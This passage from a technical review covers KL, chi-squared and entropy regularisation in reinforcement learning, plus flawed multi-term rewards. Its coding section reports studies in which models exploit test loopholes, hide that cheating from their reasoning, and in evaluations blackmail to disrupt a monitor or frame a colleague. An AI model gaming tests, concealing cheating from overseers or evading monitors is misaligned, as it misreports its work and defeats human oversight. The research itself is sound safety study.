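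The heavy-tail proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They cannot exist when the reward has a fixed maximum, as in RLVR, where the reward is 0 or 1. The hopeful result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue of real errors. In the flattery example, rewards are bounded, but the policy still goes wrong at low β because the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of reply.

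### A chi-squared penalty

KL is cheap to exploit because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)

with the average again over the trained model's answers. A model that always wrote the symbols in the flattery example would have a KL of only 18 but a χ² of about 100 million.

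Their argument starts from a definition. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. If the correlation is r, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved. This suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation.

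In the flattery example, let the true reward be 1 for the good answer and 0 for anything else. Then r is 0.995, σ is 0.28 and the suggested λ is 0.028. With this weight, the best policy under the χ² penalty gives the good answer 98% of the time and flattery 2%. A KL penalty with the same weight would give 85% flattery. A KL weight of 0.1 would also work well, so the advantage of χ² here is a wider range of safe weights. If the model must always give the same kind of reply, the good answer is the best choice for χ² weights from 0.007 to 0.47 and for KL weights from 0.038 to 0.5.

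The χ² penalty also blocks the heavy-tail trick whenever the reward's variance is finite, because the average reward can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, √χ² grows from about 100 to 10,000 as t goes from 100 to a million, while the KL falls almost to zero.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues made a second change: they penalised differences from the base policy in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of only differences in its choice of action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but led to very different glucose levels.

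These are median true rewards over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty (higher is better):

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, situations | χ², situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Watering robot | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
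| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalising situations, and switching from KL to χ² added little. In the pandemic task, a version that counted only situations, not actions, did better with KL (−10.24) than with χ² (−10.68). The watering robot gives the clearest evidence for χ².

For language models that write a single reply, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations, so only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, the χ² penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, less than the spread between KL runs (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less. The "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training could hack it with enough pressure.

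Choosing λ by the formula requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Even with that estimate, the theorem does not guarantee that any policy will beat the base policy. Penalising situations is also harder than penalising actions, because it requires training another network to estimate the divergence, which can't be calculated directly. The extra work may be more worthwhile for language models that act over many steps, where small changes in each action can add up as they did with the insulin.

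## Coding tasks with loopholes: a penalty that changes how models cheat

Many language models write their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A KL penalty usually applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, so even a penalty too weak to stop a model from cheating may affect whether its reasoning mentions the cheating. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, came across this effect in 2026 while reading rollouts from an experiment on something else.

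### Three ways to pass the tests

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on competitive programming problems. Two were Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them honestly, but the testing program had three loopholes. A solution could

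- return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with
- quit with the code for success before any test has run
- add a settings file that changes the test report to "passed".

In the main experiment, the prompt described these loopholes and told the model not to use them.

A rollout earned 1 point for putting its reasoning between the right tags and another 4 if it also passed the tests. An honest attempt that succeeds 2% of the time therefore averages 1.08 points, while a successful cheat gets 5. Both get the format point, so it gives neither an advantage. The researchers compared KL penalty weights of β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

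By a rough calculation, these weights were probably far too low to prevent cheating. Suppose the reference model uses a loophole in one rollout out of a million. A model that always cheats, but otherwise writes what the reference model would write when cheating, has a KL of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.28 points, while cheating gains 3.92. The two would be equal at β = 3.92/13.8, or about 0.28, 14 times the highest weight in the comparison. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the training algorithm (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) rescales rewards, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap.

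All four models learned to cheat under most of the weights, and the exceptions show no clear relation to the weight. One run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to cheat but later stopped, and the largest GPT-OSS model did not cheat consistently. Reports on the smaller Olmo conflict. The researchers told a reader that it had not learned to cheat at β = 0, but their appendix shows similar rates of cheating in two runs, at β = 0 and β = 0.02. The reader's runs at β = 0 reached a cheating rate of 100%.

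The weight had more effect on how quickly the model learned to cheat. In a larger set of runs on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, with β up to 0.1, the model cheated sooner and more consistently at lower weights.

In another version of the experiment, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, and the models learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The KL weight was zero throughout, so the penalty didn't stop the GPT-OSS models from cheating. They probably didn't try the loopholes often enough for training to reinforce them.

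*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that the penalty's weight made little difference when a language model judge supplied the reward. Llama-3.1-8B exploited the judge to a similar degree without a penalty and at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty prevented most of the damage from a weak judge, perhaps because the exploits in those experiments earned less reward or were rarer in the reference model.

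### Cheating that the reasoning leaves out

At β = 0, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo tended to write about the loophole and then use it. At β = 0.02, it more often wrote as though it were solving the problem and then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues call reasoning that doesn't match the output in this way unfaithful. The two runs on the smaller Olmo differed in the same way.

Two pairs of runs are weak evidence, and the researchers did not claim at first that the penalty was the cause. Three months later, a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, repeated the comparison on the larger Olmo with three random seeds. The runs with a KL penalty were consistently less faithful. Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from another family, was often unfaithful even without the penalty, and nearly always with it.

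One possible explanation is that KL charges for every token that the model changes, so a cheat that leaves the reasoning alone is cheap. This isn't quite as obvious as it sounds. After a page of honest reasoning, a sudden cheat in the code is very unlikely under the reference model, which makes the code more expensive. If the reasoning has already announced the cheat, the code is what the reference model would expect. Silence is cheaper only if it saves more on the reasoning than it adds on the code. With invented numbers:

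| | KL, reasoning | KL, code | Penalty at β = 0.02 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheat | 30 | 2 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Silent cheat | 0 | 14 | 0.28 | 5 |

The silent cheat's penalty is 0.36 points smaller than the other cheat's. That is small next to the 4 points for passing the tests, but both cheats pass, so only the penalty makes their scores differ. In the real runs, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the loss at β = 0.02.

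The log-odds formula also predicts that, at any β above zero, the best policy in the example would cheat silently almost every time it cheated, because both cheats earn the same reward. A smaller β would only weaken the push toward silent cheating. At β = 0, the objective favors neither cheat, and the outcome depends on the path training takes.

This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the follow-up, the reasoning had moved much less from the reference model in unfaithful runs than in faithful ones. That fits the explanation, but any model that kept writing ordinary reasoning would show the same thing. A better test applied the penalty to the code but not the reasoning. In the table's example, the penalty would then be 0.04 for the open cheat and still 0.28 for the silent one, so silent cheating should disappear. In the experiment, unfaithfulness fell by only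 about half. The penalty on changing the reasoning therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the only cause.

### Memorised cheats

The first explanation Golechha and colleagues suggested was memorisation. The same three loopholes work on every problem, so a model can memorise a few lines of code and add them to any answer without reasoning about them.

One reader of the original post tested something close to this on a released model. The reader deleted the reasoning before the model wrote its answer, and all 20 samples still cheated. The model got the cheat right even though it failed badly at solving the actual problem. For that model at least, the reasoning seems to have played no part in the cheating.

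The two explanations fit together, as the follow-up argues. If the model can cheat without reasoning, the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, so even a weak KL penalty can pull the reasoning back towards what the reference model would have written. The follow-up also predicts that when a model has to reason to find an exploit, the reward will keep the exploit in the reasoning despite the penalty. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always come up with one without reasoning first.

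They also tried subtracting 0.5 points whenever a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became faithful even with the KL penalty on, as the example would suggest, since 0.5 is more than the 0.36 points the model saves by staying silent. But the model still cheated, and training on a judge's opinion of the reasoning could teach a model to please the judge. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied training that penalises a model for setting off a deception detector. It reported that high enough weights on both the KL term and the detector penalty reliably produced honest models rather than ones that evaded the detector.

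### Other causes of silence

Another reader objected that, for many runs, the original study measured reasoning with a keyword search, which would count "I could use this, but I should not cheat" as a mention of cheating. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the search could be wrong and said they had used a language model as judge for the important runs. They later found that the GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the cheat in only one. The comparison on the larger Olmo is more reliable because it used the judge.

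This kind of silence can occur without a KL penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models without a KL term in the objective and gave them deliberately wrong rewards. On one task, they rewarded replies that exceeded the word limit in the prompt. On another, they rewarded code that passed some of the tests and failed others. On a third, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and they rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.

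The models learned to hack the reward in 59% to 100% of rollouts, depending on the task and model. A second language model that read only the task and the reasoning flagged an average of 18% of those rollouts. In the word-limit task, models planned carefully to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times too much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

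Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for, while training changes what they do. This could explain why some unfaithfulness remained when Golechha and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt trained new models with a description of the real reward in half of the prompts, the share of flagged rollouts rose to 85%. Their results show that silence has causes other than a KL penalty, but they didn't compare KL weights, so we can't tell how much a penalty would have added.

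### Cheating and wider misalignment

Golechha and colleagues had set out to study whether learning to cheat on code makes a model behave badly elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that it does. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), models in that study that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own training environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, among other things.

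The open models gave weaker and less consistent results. Most of the effect came from two tests. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misaligned thoughts. In the other, it works for a trading firm and can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would expand its own role. These are the most misaligned runs among those where the prompt described the loopholes:

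| Model | β | Disrupted the monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion | 0 | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo, 7 billion | 0.02 | 2% | 18% |
| Olmo, 32 billion | 0 | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0 | 18% | 4% |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Most of the cheating models did worse on the two tests than these honest ones, though the largest GPT-OSS model hardly differed. But the honest models all had β = 0.02, so the cheating runs at β = 0 differ from them in both the loopholes and β. The first two rows are also hard to interpret, because if the smaller Olmo really didn't learn to cheat at β = 0, cheating can't explain why it framed a colleague as often as the model that did.

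In the version with artificial documents, one run of the smaller Olmo framed its colleague 65% of the time and another 39%. The honest version of that model had also become more misaligned, so the increase is less certain. For the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

The follow-up found that models that cheated openly were significantly more misaligned than models that cheated silently. This held both for models trained without a KL penalty and for those trained with one plus the 0.5-point deduction for unfaithful reasoning. Since the second group also had the KL penalty, the difference seems linked to open reasoning rather than to β itself. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may internalise it more than one that has memorised a few lines of code. If so, a KL penalty would make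 a cheating model harder to monitor but less misaligned in other ways. They also note that a model with unfaithful reasoning may hide its misalignment from the tests.

Other groups have since disagreed about how strong the link between cheating and misalignment is. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with incorrect tests, running each condition four or five times. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented the rise. Golechha and colleagues had tried the same method on the smaller Olmo at β = 0.02 and saw the most misalignment with these prompts, although the rates were low and the error bars wide.

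Yudelson and Ivanov, however, found almost no wider misalignment in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which they trained without a KL penalty on a more varied set of tasks. Both models cheated often. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" first, but Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat. So open cheating does not always lead to wider misalignment, and a model can cheat silently even without a KL penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models may have learned separate tricks, but they can't rule out that their training was too weak.

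Stopping the cheating itself has worked better. Yudelson and Ivanov list it among three measures that worked in Anthropic's study, and Jose and Stastny's models were less misaligned when the loopholes were closed. The KL weights that Golechha and colleagues tried mostly failed to stop the cheating, so they could not protect against misalignment in this way. A penalty can also target the cheating directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested a penalty on rollouts that a detector flagged, using the small model Qwen3-4B in a coding task where the model could overwrite its own tests. It also tested inoculation prompting. The best method performed about as well as training with no loophole.

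## The entropy bonus: from one repeated answer to noise

In RLVR without a KL penalty, a language model's answers tend to become more alike as training goes on. The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus with weight α. The model still ends up repeating one answer if α is too low, and ends up writing random tokens if α is too high. In some experiments, no value that researchers tried avoided both problems.

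### Why training narrows a model's choices

Suppose a model starts its solutions with one of three words. It uses the first word 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. The first two always lead to a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and the third always leads to a wrong answer, which earns 0. The average reward is therefore 0.8. A word's advantage is its reward minus this average, so it is 0.2 for each of the first two words and −0.8 for the third.

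A basic reinforcement learning step changes each word's logit, the number from which the model computes the word's probability. The change is proportional to that probability times the word's advantage, because the model learns more often from words it uses more often. Here the changes are proportional to 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16. The common good word's logit rises three times as much as that of the rare, equally good word. Over many steps, this difference produces the crowding-out that Rad and colleagues found in their analysis of GRPO.

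*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the general rule for a small step:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

Here π is a token's probability, Δz is the change in its logit, and Cov is their covariance. When the logits of already likely tokens increase the most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Researchers call a steep early fall in entropy "entropy collapse". Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens cause entropy to fall in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, without tokens with negative advantages, its entropy ended at 0.015. When they left out tokens with positive advantages instead, it ended at 0.88. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it, in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy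 Entropy Flow Optimization*.

Collapse doesn't always make a model less accurate. In Jin and colleagues' ordinary runs, making four updates from each batch of rollouts instead of one lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy on maths tests was about the same (45.0% against 44.1%), but the model trained with four updates found a correct answer within 64 attempts for only 71.3% of problems, compared with 74.4% for the model trained with one. Collapse also went with overconfidence. Both problems became milder with each increase in α across the values tested (−0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002).

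Low entropy also slows further learning, because a model that always makes the same choice has nothing to compare it with. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves for a simplified policy that the gradient of the reward is at most twice the entropy. Still, learning involves some loss of entropy, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites several studies in which lowering entropy improved results.

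### A few actions or 150,000 tokens

In games and robotics, a constant α is often enough. Shen argues that language models are different because they have so many possible responses and very few of them are good.

The highest possible entropy for a choice among n options is ln n. With four actions that is 1.4, and with the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 models it is 11.9. Shen proves a limit on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best reward. If each question has only one best response, the part of this limit that comes from the bonus itself is

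α × number of steps × ln(number of actions)

At α = 0.001, this ceiling on the harm is 0.14 for a game with four actions and 100 steps. For an answer of 1,000 tokens it is 11.9, far more than the single point a correct answer earns. The actual harm may be lower, but the guarantee for small games is no use for long answers.

Most of the entropy a model can add also comes from junk tokens, which make no sense in context. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave, on average, fewer than five tokens at each position a probability above one in a million. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, then moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Moving it to one sensible alternative raises the entropy from zero to 0.056, while spreading it evenly over 150,000 other tokens raises it to 0.175. The entropy bonus is therefore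 about three times as large for junk. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten junk tokens.

Shen also tested a toy problem with 100,000 actions. An ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were good, but not when five or fewer were.

### Sweeps of the coefficient

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried five constant values of α while continuing to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. At α = 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed into noise, which happened sooner at larger values.

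They tested no values between 0.0001 and 0.0005. A constant value there might have worked, or it might only have delayed one of the two failures.

In an earlier pair of runs by the same team, however, α = 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. Both values ruined the model in the later sweep.

The training data may explain part of this. He and colleagues did another pair of runs, both with α at 0.001, that differed only in the set of maths problems used for training. Entropy fell steadily with one set and rose steadily with the other. Jin and colleagues found that entropy generally ends lower when the training problems are fewer or more alike, so even two maths datasets can need different weights.

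The effect of raising α also depends on how hard the problems are. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy school problems and on hard competition problems. Raising α improved accuracy on the hard set and lowered it on the easy one. But at α = 0.1, accuracy suddenly dropped on both, and the answers became much longer.

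*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared α = 0.001 and 0.005 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the higher value, entropy exploded by step 40. At the lower value, entropy didn't explode, but the bonus did little to stop its early fall. Average accuracy with the lower value was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% with no bonus.

A value can also work for a while and then fail. In Shen's runs on a smaller Qwen model, α = 0.002 held entropy steady until about step 175. Entropy then began to swing widely, and test scores stopped improving.

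### How entropy runs away

Jiang and colleagues compared their model before training and after its entropy exploded. Before training, a few sensible tokens had nearly all the probability at each position, and entropy was high only at a small number of words that steer the reasoning, such as "Then". After the explosion, probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, entropy was high at almost every position, and the text was mostly meaningless. Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which one strange token makes the next harder to predict.

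A simplified calculation suggests why there may be no stable middle. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each of them junk with probability q, and a single junk token ruins it. A clean answer earns 1. If h(q) is the entropy of one token when the junk is spread evenly over 150,000 possibilities, the total score is

J = (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000α × h(q)

A little more junk raises J whenever

α × [ln((1 − q)/q) + 11.9] > (1 − q)⁹⁹⁹

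The right-hand side is the chance that the rest of the answer is clean. It falls quickly as q rises, because one more junk token does no harm in an answer that is already ruined. The left-hand side hardly changes. For each α there is therefore a dividing line:

| α | Junk share at the dividing line | Answers still clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.64% | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 0.40% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.17% | 18% |

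Training removes junk below the line, but above it training adds more until the output is noise. The robot vacuum changed in a similar way, from resting for most of the day to resting permanently. A larger α lowers the line, which fits the earlier explosions in the Skywork sweep.

The line also depends on the problems. If the model solves only one in ten even when it writes cleanly, the right-hand side shrinks to a tenth. At α = 0.01, more junk then raises the score however little there is at the start. (Real models can recover from some odd tokens, so the true thresholds will differ.)

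Hu and colleagues directly tested whether unlikely tokens cause the damage. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over eight attempts. Accuracy was 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus on the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with the bonus restricted to the most likely tokens. These results support the explanation, but the drop with the full bonus is only about one and a half problems, and each figure comes from one training run. The restricted bonus was also barely better than no bonus.

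### Steering towards a target entropy

Since no constant weight suited every run, He and colleagues made the weight respond to the entropy. They chose a target of 0.2 and used

α = c if entropy is at or below 0.2, and α = 0 otherwise

The number c starts at zero. It rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. A constant α of 0.005 ruined the model in the sweep, but here the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target.

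This prevented collapse and improved test scores in a run that had collapsed without it. But entropy remained unstable in that run, which made four updates per batch. The researchers suspect the bonus was still raising the probability of unintended tokens, and they recommend the method only for one or two updates per batch.

The target also has to be chosen. When Jin and colleagues tried the same method, a target of 0.2 gave an average accuracy of 43.1%, lower than in their runs with no bonus. A target of 0.37, the model's entropy before training, gave 45.4%.

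Zhang and colleagues set the target as a fraction of the starting entropy, which varies widely between models and datasets. They also gave each question its own weight:

weight = α × max(0, ρ − g)/ρ

Here g is the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and ρ is a cutoff, usually 0.2. A question the model solves 5% of the time gets three quarters of the full weight, and one it solves half the time gets none. As in the Skywork method, α rises when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it.

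With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four maths tests was 46.0% with no bonus, 48.8% with a tuned constant α and 55.4% with the full method. The best target was 40% of the starting entropy. Results were nearly as good up to 60%, but got worse at 30% or less and above 80%. The cutoff ρ mattered less, with accuracy ranging from 53.5% at ρ = 1 to 55.8% at ρ = 0, where only questions that the model never solves get a bonus.

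Shen uses a range for the entropy instead of a single target, and also sets limits on α. These limits were 0.0006 and 0.009 for one model and dataset, and 0.00004 and 0.001 for another. So an adaptive method can still need someone to work out roughly how large the weight should be.

### Rewarding only some of the entropy

Other methods change which entropy earns the bonus. Jiang and colleagues apply two filters. At each position, they keep only the likeliest tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, rescale these to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy from them. They then keep only the positions in the answer where this entropy is highest. If H is the average over those positions and H₀ is its value at the start of training, the total score is

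task score − α(H − H₀)²

The squared term penalises entropy above H₀ as well as below it, so it no longer rewards spreading out further once H reaches H₀. The table gives average scores over five maths tests. "Majority vote" means the most common of 8 or 32 answers counts as the model's answer.

| Method | Majority vote | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary bonus, α = 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
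| Full method | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| Without the token filter | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| Without the position filter | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| Without the squared term | 44.3% | 30.6% |

Surprisingly, in the last row, which used both filters but an ordinary bonus, entropy rose far too high even at α = 0.0001, a tenth of the value that had been safe without filters. Keeping junk tokens out of the bonus was therefore not enough to control entropy. Entropy may have risen because the bonus is now averaged over a few positions, which pushes each of them much harder.

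Hu and colleagues try to get variety between whole answers instead of between single tokens. In half of the attempts at each problem, they add a line to the prompt with a random number from 1 to 10. They then maximise

task score + α × [½ × entropy without a number − entropy with a number]

The second entropy term rewards the model for committing to one approach when the prompt contains a number, and different numbers can lead to different approaches. At test time, the prompt contains no number.

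Across five maths tests, this raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 66.0% on a model that already reasoned well, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. It also worked with a wide range of α values, scoring 62.1% on AIME 2024 at both 0.002 and 0.005, and 57.1% at 0.5. The score was more sensitive to the factor of ½. Raising it to 1 made training unstable and reduced the score to 52.5%, and lowering it to 0.05 gave 58.3%.

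### Clipping rare tokens less tightly

The narrowing can also be slowed without a bonus. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and a rule called clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the batch began. This restricts rare tokens but not common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, which it can never reach.

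The clip-higher method raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one at 20%. In runs that collapsed under the usual limit, He and colleagues found that upper limits of 25% and 26.5% slowed the collapse and improved test scores. At 28%, the value DAPO recommends, entropy rose sharply and scores did not improve.

Entropy also rose in Jin and colleagues' runs at the same 28%, but the model stayed usable. Jiang and colleagues used 28% on the same model, and entropy still collapsed unless they added a strong enough bonus. The limit seems to depend on the set-up about as much as α does.

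Two further methods act only on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance in the entropy formula. Clip-Cov blocks some of the updates from these tokens. KL-Cov adds a penalty when the trained model's probabilities for these tokens move away from those of the model that produced the rollouts. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to 0.02% of tokens.

Verma tried Clip-Cov after other attempts to control entropy had failed, and entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the methods tested on a 3-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy with Clip-Cov on one maths test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none still contained a final answer in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed,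 which left little reward signal to learn from, and most updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

Jin and colleagues propose adjusting the weight on tokens with positive advantages, since these drive the collapse. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and otherwise rises by 0.05, but always stays between 0 and 1. They compared this with several of the other remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

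| Method | Final entropy | Single attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| No remedy, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-higher, 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
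| Adjusted positive weight | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

The final entropies differed by a factor of 30, but accuracy on single attempts stayed within three percentage points. The remedies improved the number of problems solved in 64 attempts more, though making only one update per batch helped about as much as most of them. The gains were much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues reported, so the benefit of controlling entropy probably depends heavily on the model and on how badly it would otherwise have collapsed.

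## Rewards with several hand-set terms: traffic, driving and answer length

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are standard terms, and engineers usually tune one weight at a time. The reward for a simulated driver more often has a separately weighted term for each thing its designers care about, such as progress, comfort and avoiding crashes. Rewards for language models that reason before answering are now similar, with points for correctness, brevity and the right format.

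### Unchanged weights, more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They scored each agent on a "true" reward that played no part in its training. Four of the nine rewards had the right terms in the wrong proportions, which they call misweighting. These are the results for those four as the agents' networks grew:

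| Simulation | What counted for too little | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health | No | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No | No |

The other five rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them lowered the true reward. This suggests that misweighting is the milder flaw, though other results in the paper make that less certain. With the misweighted Riverraid reward, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. For a misweighted reward in a merging task, apparently the one for acceleration, one of the researchers labelled seven of ten trained policies problematic.

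The categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that ignored political cost as measuring the wrong thing, but omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Larger networks trained on that reward imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness.

The clearest sudden change came in the traffic task, where the agent controlled cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy road. The true reward depended on commute times, and the flawed one on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

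As an invented example, suppose there are 20 cars. If the last one merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 22 and the average across all 20 is 20.9. Stopping scores higher for a network of any size, but the smaller networks hadn't learned to do it. A more capable agent can reach behaviours that a weaker one can't, so agents trained with the same reward weights can learn different exploits.

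Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks. When they gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. But greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, with a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, agents with larger networks flew better and earned more game points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

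Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced the traffic exploit. Agents trained on average speed got a true reward of about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy based on human driving and −930 for agents trained on the true reward. With their χ² penalty on situations and actions, the agents trained on speed reached −1,150, so training on even this badly flawed reward could improve on the human-like policy.

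The evidence on capability is less consistent for language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, with a hack rate of 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. Models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families had similar rates. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons between models also reflect differences in training, prompting and tasks. It cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant with more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

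More capable models are also better at honest work, which can keep them from returning to hacking, as with the stronger solver in *From Rebound to Remedy*. This can help in coding, where an honest solution can earn as much reward as a cheat, but not on the ramp, where stopping earns more than even the smoothest merge.

### How much progress makes up for a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a simple arithmetic check. It compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would say the parked car did better, but seven of the nine published driving rewards that they could score this way gave the crashing car more reward.

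The 2023 journal version by Knox and colleagues shows the sums. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress. Total collision damage cost 0.00002 points, and leaving the lane completely cost another 2. These are the totals for four of the seven rewards. The last column, calculated from the same weights and assumed speeds, is the distance a car must drive to earn back the penalties for crashing and leaving its lane:

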